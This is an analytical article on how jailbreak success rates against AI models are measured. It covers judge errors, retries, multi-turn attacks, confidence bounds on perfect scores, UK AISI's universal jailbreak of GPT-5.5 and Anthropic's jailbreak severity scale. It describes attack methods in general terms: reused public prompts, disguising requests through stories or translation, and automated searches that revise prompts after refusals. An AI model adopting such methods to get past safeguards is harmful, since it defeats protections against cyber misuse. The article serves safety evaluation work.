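*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels. It concluded that much of the apparent success of attacks that generate many candidate answers comes from judges wrongly marking answers as harmful. The judges it tested did only slightly better than chance, but another automated judge had already marked every answer in the sample as a successful attack. The sample therefore left out obvious refusals, which are easier to classify.

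Both effects appear in another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. They sent each of their 50 requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times, unchanged and at a common default setting. With one try per request, none of the three judges had counted any successes. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase check, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the language-model judge. The researchers' own informal reading put it at about 42%. Repeating the requests did get harmful answers out of a model that had refused at first, but more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase check were artefacts of the marking.

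### How strict should the judges be?

Franco tried to reduce judging errors by having five language models from different companies rate each answer. An answer counted only if at least four of them classified it as harmful. He kept every vote, so the rates can be recalculated under other rules. The figures below cover the two types of attack used on all three tested models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
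|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest if the rule requires only one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if it requires three or more. The ratio between those two models' rates also varies with the rule, from roughly 1:1 to 3:1.

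The judges' strictness varied widely. Of the answers an initial scorer had flagged, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Requiring all five judges to agree therefore gives nearly the same result as using Gemini alone. An earlier version of the study used a panel of three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it reviewed and so contributed almost nothing. Rates from the two versions aren't comparable, even for the same model.

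Franco read a small sample of the confirmed answers himself. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the forbidden material. A judge that gives too much weight to an opening refusal would miss these answers.

A stricter panel can't correct for differences in how the models were attacked. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and with a newer attacking model, which may explain part of its higher rate. Fable 5 also answered fewer of the attacks than Opus 4.8 did (56.1% compared with 91.0%). Among answered attacks, the automated search succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. That comparison is useful for understanding the models, but the success rate over all attacks is the better measure of protection, because an attacker gains nothing from an unanswered attack.

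### Would the answer work?

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Anthropic's rubrics, for example, rewarded answers that resembled an unguarded model's, and testers learned to exploit this. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) proposes checking whether the instructions are correct. The system splits an answer into steps, looks up evidence for each step on the web, works out which steps depend on others and checks that they come in a possible order. A language model then scores how far someone could get by following the steps.

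Researchers reassessed answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. In three of the benchmarks, 22.1% to 51.0% of the answers failed the new test, while in the fourth every answer passed. Those percentages come from small samples of 49 to 68 answers. The researchers also tested 154 answers that models had deliberately made wrong. Existing judges accepted 57% to 96% of them, and the new system accepted 42.2%, which is better but still a lot.

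A test of correctness suits a question like whether a novice could follow a dangerous procedure. It would understate a safeguard failure in areas where the developer wants the model to refuse outright, because a wrong answer about a biological weapon still shows that the refusal didn't hold. (Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, which is one reason why its answers may be wrong.)

### How harmful were the requests?

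A high attack success rate means little if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that models complied 31% to 52% of the time with no jailbreak. One request was for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests in the politics category, only one was clearly for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

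The overall rate also depends on the mix of topics tested. In the Italian study, Fable 5.1 had the highest overall rate under the four-judge rule, but on cybersecurity requests alone its rate was 1.17%, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing between those two models on cyber risk.

Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, scores the request separately from the response. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) says that graders first rate how harmful the request is without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent request look malicious and a harmless answer makes a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much closer the whole conversation brought the user to causing harm, which catches cases where an attacker collected a tool in pieces. The two scores determine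 severity. Scale rates a working vulnerability scanner as a medium finding if the user wants to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user has named a target.

A success rate would count each scanner as one success. Scale used this simpler measure for its headline comparison. It gave six models 1,849 cyber prompts and had a language model judge whether each response was a violation. The worst open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%.

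### One message or a conversation?

Scale's comparison gave each model a single message, but real attackers can follow up, rephrase and build towards a request gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models in May 2026, using 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks within longer conversations.

| Model | Single message | Longer conversation |
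|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 15 models on single messages, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversations. It is odd for a model to resist long attacks better than short ones. A likely explanation is that the two tests differed in more than length. Cisco chose to include messages that had worked well before, and those may have suited some models' weaknesses more than others'. Each conversation also contained nearly five attacks on average, and Cisco counted each attack separately, so a rate per conversation would probably be higher.

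Cisco sells products for securing AI systems, so it stands to gain if buyers think models are unsafe on their own. It tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add, and its report doesn't explain how much of the marking people did and how much software did. Cisco's warning against relying on single-message tests is still sound, because GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages but more than twice as easy to break in conversation.

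### What should a reader check before comparing two rates?

The best comparisons come from a single study that used the same requests, number of tries and judge on both systems. For rates from different studies, a reader needs to know:

- what one test was, how many tries it allowed, and whether one success was enough
- whether the attack was on the bare model or on the whole system with its safeguards
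- which requests the testers used, and whether a helpful answer to them would really have broken the rules
- who or what judged the answers, with what threshold, and how often that judge was wrong about these particular models and attacks
- whether the attacker could continue the conversation or revise the attack
- whether anyone checked that the answers would work
- how often the plain request succeeded with the same number of tries
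- how many requests there were, since in a set of 50 each one is worth two percentage points

Similar attack success rates can come from different tests. Franco's rate for Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests was 0.28%, and Scale's rate for the best two closed models on cyber prompts was under 1%. Half of Franco's attempts were automated searches that revised their prompts after a refusal, and four of five judges had to confirm each success. Scale used single messages written by people, and one judge marked the results. A model could do well on Scale's test and badly on Franco's.

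## What does it mean when every malicious query succeeds?

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that "elicited violative content across all malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided". The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model uses tools and works through a task over many steps. Developing it took six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI published almost nothing else about the attack, so any interpretation has to rely on the system card's wording.

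### What did OpenAI report?

Testers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) defines a "complete" universal jailbreak as one that worked on all six prompts the testers received, and a "partial" one as working on at least four. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, counted a jailbreak as universal in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. UK AISI's jailbreak meets all of these thresholds, at least on the queries that OpenAI supplied.

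"Violative" means the output broke OpenAI's rules. For GPT-5.5, those rules covered malware and credential theft, but the safeguards also blocked large-scale automated vulnerability research for anyone outside the trusted access programme. The successes could therefore have ranged from working malware to help that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. The word "malicious" suggests the worse end of that range, but OpenAI gives no breakdown.

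OpenAI supplied the queries here and presumably picked requests that it particularly wanted its safeguards to block, which makes failing to block any of them more serious. Still, the queries aren't a random sample of what attackers would ask.

The multi-turn result is the most worrying part of the finding because OpenAI relies on its safeguards to repeatedly obstruct a long cyberattack. A jailbreak that keeps working throughout the attack removes much of that protection.

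The six hours were spent developing the jailbreak, and someone with a finished copy would need far less time to use it. OpenAI doesn't say how many people shared the work. UK AISI had also broken the safeguards on earlier OpenAI models, so its experts already had relevant experience.

The finding applies to the version that UK AISI attacked. OpenAI then updated that version, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. The system card also states that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from "these campaigns", which were run separately by outside testers other than UK AISI.

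### What did OpenAI leave out?

OpenAI had disclosed more about UK AISI's previous attempt. In about ten hours of manual work on GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that scored "0.778 pass@200" on a set of forbidden cyber requests, meaning that about 78% of the requests succeeded at least once in 200 tries. If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of only 0.75% per try would have produced that score.

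OpenAI didn't give the number of requests then either, but the reported figure of 0.778 narrows it down. If each request counted as either broken or unbroken, and there were no more than 150 of them, 0.778 can only be seven-ninths, rounded, so the number of requests would be a multiple of nine, such as 9 or 18.

For GPT-5.5 there is no such clue, and OpenAI doesn't mention retries. The number of tries matters because, with 200 per query, a method that worked only once in 44 attempts would still have about a 90% chance of breaking all of ten equally hard queries. With one try per query, it would almost never break even two. A defender might catch an attacker who relies on retries by the number of failures, but would have no failures to notice if the method worked every time.

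OpenAI also doesn't identify the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on answers that people had already labelled. One of the two test sets contained 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but its reported scores imply that it counted 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly.

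The best of the six judges still wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed answers as successes in Mu's other test set, which did include refusals. Each retry would add another chance for such an error. False positives probably don't explain the GPT-5.5 result, since UK AISI's experts presumably read at least some of the answers. But anyone who publishes a 100% success rate should state whether experts read the answers.

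OpenAI also published no evidence of how useful GPT-5.5's answers were once it was jailbroken. For GPT-5.6, it reported that UK AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as exploit development and "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public cybersecurity benchmarks. It is reasonable to guess that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak was similar.

### How much does a perfect score prove?

If a jailbreak succeeds on a share p of all malicious queries, the chance that it succeeds on n randomly chosen ones is pⁿ. A low p makes a perfect score unlikely. To find the lowest value that remains plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

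pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% lower confidence bound. If testers used this method repeatedly, the bound would be at or below the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Queries, all successful | 95% lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |

A method that succeeds on every query in a test could still fail on almost a third of malicious queries if the test had eight queries, or on up to about 6% if it had fifty. For larger tests, the "rule of three" approximates the lower bound on the success rate as 1 − 3/n, where n is the number of queries. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) proposes more accurate approximations, but anyone with a calculator can use the exact formula.

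The usual formula for error bars fails when every malicious query succeeds. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, which is zero, so the error bars have no width. Three successes out of three would look as certain as three thousand out of three thousand. The formula can also understate uncertainty when some queries fail. In one simulation with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson intervals, which remain reasonable for small samples, or Bayesian ones, which start from an assumption about which rates are plausible. If that assumption is that every rate is equally likely, ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of 76% on the success rate and a 92% chance that the next query will succeed.

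All of these methods treat the queries as independent draws from the population that the tester cares about, but real sets of queries are often more repetitive. Suppose a set of ten contains five versions of one request and five of another. If versions of the same request always succeed or fail together, the test contains only two independent results, and the bound falls from 74% to 22%.

### Why do the queries have to be fresh?

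The formula also assumes that the tester chose the jailbreak before seeing the queries. Red-teamers usually see the queries first and revise the attack until it succeeds on them.

Suppose a tester tries 500 variations of an attack on eight malicious queries, and each variation has a true success rate of 50%. Any one variation has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding on all eight, but if the results are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 500 will. If one does, the tester submits it and reports eight out of eight. The formula then gives a lower bound of 69%, even though the true rate is 50% and the variation would succeed on only about four of the next eight queries.

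Real variations on an attack resemble one another, so a perfect score by luck would be less likely than in this example. It is still possible, and it is more likely when there are fewer queries.

Testers often know the scored queries in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes campaigns in which participants received the eight queries their attacks had to get the model to answer, and OpenAI did the same with its six prompts for GPT-5.3-Codex. Knowing the queries makes it easier for attackers to find weaknesses, so the result is more reassuring when they fail, but a successful attack's score overstates how well it would work on other queries. OpenAI doesn't say whether UK AISI developed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak using the same queries on which it scored 100%.

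Testing the finished jailbreak on new tasks solves the problem, and it can show that the jailbreak is less effective than it seemed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, the benchmark of longer cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the safeguards' blocking switched off, but only 10.0% with blocking on. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the successes, even though the jailbreak met OpenAI's definition of universal and OpenAI had not yet added further mitigations.

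The GPT-5.5 finding is serious even if the jailbreak's true success rate was well below 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures a rate from red-teaming that provides an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. UK AISI showed that one method could defeat the safeguards on every request in a list that OpenAI had chosen. An attacker wouldn't care much whether that method worked on 75% or 99% of other requests, because they could rephrase the ones that failed.

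The exact rate matters more to someone comparing two versions of a system. If a jailbreak succeeded on eight of eight queries before an update and on six of eight new ones afterwards, the update may have had no effect. Even if it had none, two failures among the sixteen results would both fall after the update 23% of the time.

### Weak safeguards, an expert's method or a pooled total?

Two systems with scores of 100% can differ greatly in how hard they are to break. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked it directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every time. They then tried three kinds of attack that needed little skill, and these succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

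One of the three attacks scored 100% and took about 15 minutes. It reused, word for word, a prompt that someone had posted on social media for breaking the previous DeepSeek model. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and scored 99.6% each. Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of queries, but if 99.6% is a simple share, there were at least 223, so these results are probably much more precise than a perfect score on eight or ten queries. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

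These results indicate that the safeguards are generally weak. Blocking one of the three methods would leave two that work almost as well. DeepSeek also can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

GPT-5.5 seems to have been much harder to break than Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 put together by experts. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks. On GPT-5.5, none were. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are a large part of what a skilled human tester does. The results were also reported in July, after OpenAI had updated the safeguards that UK AISI broke, so they can't show how the earlier version would have done.

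Even so, UK AISI's result most likely means that a strong system had a vulnerability that experts could find but common techniques would mostly miss. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, a difference that a 100% success rate for both would hide.

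(A clean result against common techniques has limits of its own. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random combinations means that up to about 0.3% of all such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so that would leave room for 300,000.)

The two models also differ in what a jailbreak gives the attacker. CAISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 32% of the challenges in one cybersecurity benchmark, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. An attacker who completely bypasses the weaker safeguards therefore gets the less capable model, at least for cyberattacks.

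A score of 100% can also come from pooling the results of several methods, none of which works on every query. If five testers at the bookshop each find a trick that spoils ten of the fifty novels, and no two tricks spoil the same novel, the team's pooled success rate is 100%, even though each trick worked on only 20% of them.

In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 on 50 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400. They ran an automated search for jailbreaks and defined the success rate as the share of requests for which the search found one. It succeeded on all 50. In the same test, the success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

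The 50 items in the test were harmful requests, and the algorithm had to find a way to get each one answered. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers had used 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, which wrongly suggests that they had a list of ready-made tricks that all worked. We can't tell from the test whether any single prompt would have worked for all 50 requests.

The result is good evidence for a different claim, that the search would probably have found a jailbreak for at least 94% of the full set of 400 requests. Cisco sampled its 50 requests at random from that set, so the 94% bound for 50 out of 50 applies to all of it. Tailoring the attack to each request doesn't undermine this, because the researchers were testing the search itself. The whole assessment, including the search, cost less than $50.

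### What should a report of a 100% result contain?

The published accounts of these three tests answer different questions:

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scored 100% | One expert method | One public prompt | An automated search for each request |
| Number of queries | Not stated | Not stated | 50, chosen at random |
| Tries per query | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
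| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | Software, with human oversight |
| Ability left after the jailbreak | Not stated | Nearly all | Not stated |
| Effort | Six hours | About 15 minutes | Under $50 |

A report could fill these gaps in a paragraph. Here is one for an imaginary system, with invented numbers:

One jailbreak, changed only to insert each new request, drew forbidden output on all 40 cyber queries that the testers had not seen while developing it (95% lower confidence bound of 93%). The testers allowed up to three tries per query, and 31 queries succeeded on the first. Two experts marked every answer against written criteria and disagreed about one. Ten of the queries were long tasks, of which the jailbroken model completed eight and a version without safeguards completed nine. All safeguards were on except account bans, and the testers could see the classifiers' labels.

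A reader could infer from this that the method is broad, works fairly reliably on the first try and does little damage to the model's abilities. The report should also break down the results by type of request, so readers can tell whether the forty queries were forty different problems. If the 100% came from several methods, the report should give each method's success rate beside the total.

None of this information would tell an attacker how to carry out the jailbreak. OpenAI had already published much of the same information about its own campaign against the safety reasoner in February. That campaign involved six prompts and 21 submissions, and produced six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, served as the judge.

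## How do the breadth and the depth of a jailbreak differ?

The breadth of a jailbreak is the number of distinct harmful requests or tasks it unlocks. Its depth is how much dangerous capability it unlocks on a given task, compared with what the attacker could already do. UK AISI's perfect score against GPT-5.5 measures breadth and provides little evidence of depth, since a jailbreak might unlock a thousand answers that are all in library books. A narrow jailbreak might also be deep, if the one answer it unlocks is not available anywhere else.

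Published frameworks usually call depth "capability gain" or "uplift", but the meaning of "breadth" is less settled. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a bug bounty programme's 0-to-10 scoring system, in which breadth means how many AI models and vendors a technique affects. A technique that got ten companies' models to answer the same request would count as broad under this system, even if it worked for no other request. The score also includes how dangerous the outputs are, which differs somewhat from depth because a dangerous answer adds little for someone who could have found it with a search engine.

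### Four combinations

In the bookshop example, breadth is the number of novels whose endings a trick gives away, and depth depends on whether a customer could have learned those endings another way. A trick that spoils one Victorian classic is narrow and shallow, since the ending is in any encyclopedia. A trick that spoils every classic in the shop is broad but still shallow. A trick that spoils one novel due out next month is narrow but deep, and the novel's publisher would probably mind that more than the spoiling of all the classics. A trick that spoils every forthcoming novel is both broad and deep.

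The same combinations occur in cybersecurity:

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A tutorial example of one well-known attack | One unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers |
| Broad | Textbook advice on almost any hacking question | Working exploits for almost any target |

Broad, shallow jailbreaks can have high attack success rates. The translation attack that ranked first under a check for refusal phrases is an extreme case, because many of its "successes" gave the attacker no help.

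Narrow, deep jailbreaks are easier to overlook because testers have little reason to report them when a campaign pays only for universal ones. A company that ranks its findings by breadth alone could address the most dangerous one last.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, soon after a reported jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 going offline. The scale covers both breadth and depth, and scores each jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic had started the work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted defenders early access to models with strong cyber abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a shared standard would help developers triage new findings and describe the risk consistently to governments.

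**Capability gain** measures a jailbreak's depth, which is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit frameworks. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws and only five are real, finding those five takes much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

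Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. In an early outline reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.

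**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak receives the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

Anthropic uses capability gain for expertise in hacking and ease of weaponization for expertise in working with language models. A jailbreak could therefore require a very skilled prompter and still be no help to a competent hacker. It could also take little prompting skill and help even a competent hacker.

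The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were three times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples from Anthropic that cover the whole range. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. An example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

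### Why does zero capability gain end the scoring?

If capability gain is zero, the assessor records CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak could get a high total. For example, a famous prompt that works the first time and makes a model recite tutorials on every kind of cyberattack would score highly for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, but it would help an attacker no more than reading the tutorials would.

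There is also a mathematical reason to treat capability gain differently. Adding scores works for factors that multiply, as long as each point stands for a fixed multiple. If each point meant a threefold increase in seriousness, two points on one axis and one on another would mean a 27-fold increase (3 × 3 × 3). But a score of 0 on such a scale means multiplying by one, which leaves the result unchanged. That is reasonable for breadth, where a score of 0 still leaves the attacker one vulnerability. It is wrong for capability gain, because the whole product should be zero when the attacker gains nothing, and a sum can't do that without a special rule.

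(Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic "in spirit" and doesn't claim that each point on each axis is worth the same multiple. The arithmetic is a way of making sense of the design, and shouldn't be taken as a measurement of risk.)

Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a single output severe enough to require a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

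Making the adjustment one-way seems wise, since a developer may be grading a jailbreak of its own product and would have a motive to lower the result. The motive remains, though, and the developer could still argue for a lower capability gain score. If that score fell to zero, the other three axes wouldn't matter.

### The same output at two different times

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a huge amount of business software uses. Anthropic illustrates how capability gain depends on the date by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

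The jailbroken model does the same thing in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. Two take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives the attacker something they couldn't have got elsewhere, so the scale treats it as more severe. In the third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

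Despite the zero, attackers can still use Log4Shell to break into any server whose owner never installed the fix. They don't need a jailbroken model to find the flaw, so blocking the jailbreak wouldn't stop them.

The example also shows why a CJS level should have a date. The floor stops an assessor from marking down a score at the time, but a later assessment can still come out lower because better tools have appeared.

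### How much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak?

To estimate depth, testers need to know how capable the jailbroken model is and what the attacker could do without it. OpenAI's CyberGym experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol addresses only how capable the model remains. Its results make more sense next to the score that the model reached without a jailbreak:

| | Blocking off | Blocking on |
|---|---|---|
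| No jailbreak | 83.6% | Not reported |
| Best automated jailbreak | 83.0% | 10.0% at first, 0% after further mitigations |

The 83.6% score measures the model's ability on these tasks, presumably with blocking off, since OpenAI gives it as the comparison for a run without blocking. Sol reached that score without a jailbreak, which suggests that its own refusals didn't hinder it much. In this test, the jailbreak therefore served mainly to get past the other safeguards.

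The 83.0% score shows how much the jailbreak itself lowers the model's performance. A jailbreak adds material unrelated to the task, which could confuse the model or make its answers worse. Here the score fell by 0.6 percentage points, less than 1% of the original score, and a drop that small could easily be chance. If the jailbreak had scored 40% with blocking off, a low score with blocking on might have reflected the damage the jailbreak did to the model's answers more than the strength of OpenAI's safeguards.

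The 10.0% reflects the effects of both the jailbreak and the safeguards. Because the jailbreak did so little damage to the model, nearly all of the drop from 83.0% must come from blocking. Even safeguards that rarely block a call could cause a drop this large, because CyberGym tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. If one block ended an attempt, stopping just 1% of calls at random would cut the success rate to about 11% over 200 calls.

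We can't tell how much of the 10.0% was due to the jailbreak, because OpenAI doesn't report the score for plain requests with blocking on. The jailbreak accounts for the full 10.0% if the safeguards would have stopped every plain request, but only four points if they would have let 6% through anyway. OpenAI also doesn't say which tasks the attacker still solved. They may have been the short, easy ones, in which case blocking made the jailbreak shallower as well as narrower.

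The 0% result shows only that OpenAI's further mitigations stopped this particular attack. UK AISI expected more testing to reveal jailbreaks similar to the ones it had reported.

None of the four scores measures uplift, because none accounts for what the attacker could do without the jailbreak. The CAISI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 32% gives a rough idea of how to include this. A jailbreak that preserved all of GPT-5.5's ability would let someone who already had DeepSeek's model solve at least another 39% of the challenges. The same jailbreak would look much deeper if the attacker had no AI model.

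### The jailbreak tax

Research from 2025 had given reason to hope that jailbreaks would usually do more damage to a model's abilities. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are right, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They used eight jailbreaks to get the answers. Every jailbreak got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss the researchers called the jailbreak tax.

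One likely cause of the drop in answer quality is that many attacks disguise the question. They may turn it into a story, translate it or have another model rewrite it, and each change can obscure the original problem. A jailbreak that makes answers much worse is broad but shallow, because the model agrees to help with everything but gives little useful help.

The strongest attacks on recent models seem to reduce the models' performance very little. The drop was 0.6 points in OpenAI's test and also small in FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results don't refute the earlier research, because the newer tests looked at different kinds of attack. The 2025 study used eight representative jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI tested the best result of a very large automated search.

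Some attackers therefore face a jailbreak tax, but developers can't rely on it as a safeguard, because a serious attacker will try several methods and keep the one that leaves the model most useful.

### Who chooses the baseline?

Every capability gain score depends on a judgement about what attackers already have. Anthropic compares the jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment, including "comparable publicly deployed resources". The assessor still has to decide which tools count and which attackers to imagine using them. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common industry approach.

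Capability gain on the CJS scale depends on whether the output helps cybersecurity experts and not only novices. In biology, by contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes developers converging on a threshold of "non-expert uplift". A jailbreak that raised a beginner to the level of a trained technician could be a crisis under a biological framework, while its cyber equivalent would probably get a modest score. This difference is partly justified, because beginners in cybercrime can already get ready-made tools and there are many experienced criminals. Still, it means that the CJS scale shouldn't be applied to biological jailbreaks without changes.

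The baseline can also move quickly. In February, the Frontier Model Forum warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that looks advanced today may become commonplace. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could build complete cyber exploits on its own. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

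Suppose someone jailbreaks Fable 5 today and gets it to build exploits that GLM-5.3 could also have built. The same jailbreak would probably have received a high capability gain score in April but should receive a much lower one now. Its severity has fallen even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. The lower rating is correct for a company deciding how urgently to fix its own model, because the fix would prevent less harm than before. But a government would be wrong to add up the CJS levels of recent jailbreaks and treat a falling total as evidence that the world was getting safer.

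Anthropic's definition of the baseline may also leave a loophole, because it is unclear whether a rival's model counts as it behaves with its safeguards on or after someone has broken them. If two companies' models could each be jailbroken into doing the same dangerous thing, each company might point to the other's model as an existing tool and rate its own jailbreak as having zero capability gain. The stricter reading, with safeguards on, would prevent this, but it would exaggerate the gain whenever a rival's safeguards are so weak that attackers can ignore them, as seems to be the case for GLM-5.3. A sensible compromise would be to count what attackers can reliably get in practice, and to have someone other than the developer decide what that is. The US government's CAISI has published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, so some of the evidence for an independent baseline already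 exists.

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, raises a broader version of this worry, arguing that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its security standards, run the scale. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, so he has a stake in the outcome. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed a jailbreak rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the rating as covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal could get developers to use the same terms, but it doesn't give an independent body control of the rating.

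### Can one narrow output be severe enough alone?

Anthropic says that what a jailbreak produces could justify a higher level even if the technique was narrow or unreliable. Its main example is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. Log4Shell would have fitted that description in December 2021.

The scores alone might not show this. A jailbreak that finds one such flaw gets 0 for breadth, and if a trusted researcher reports it privately, it gets 0 for discoverability too. Compare it with a jailbreak that is mediocre in every respect, using invented scores:

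| Axis | One critical flaw | Mediocre all round |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 2 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **5** |

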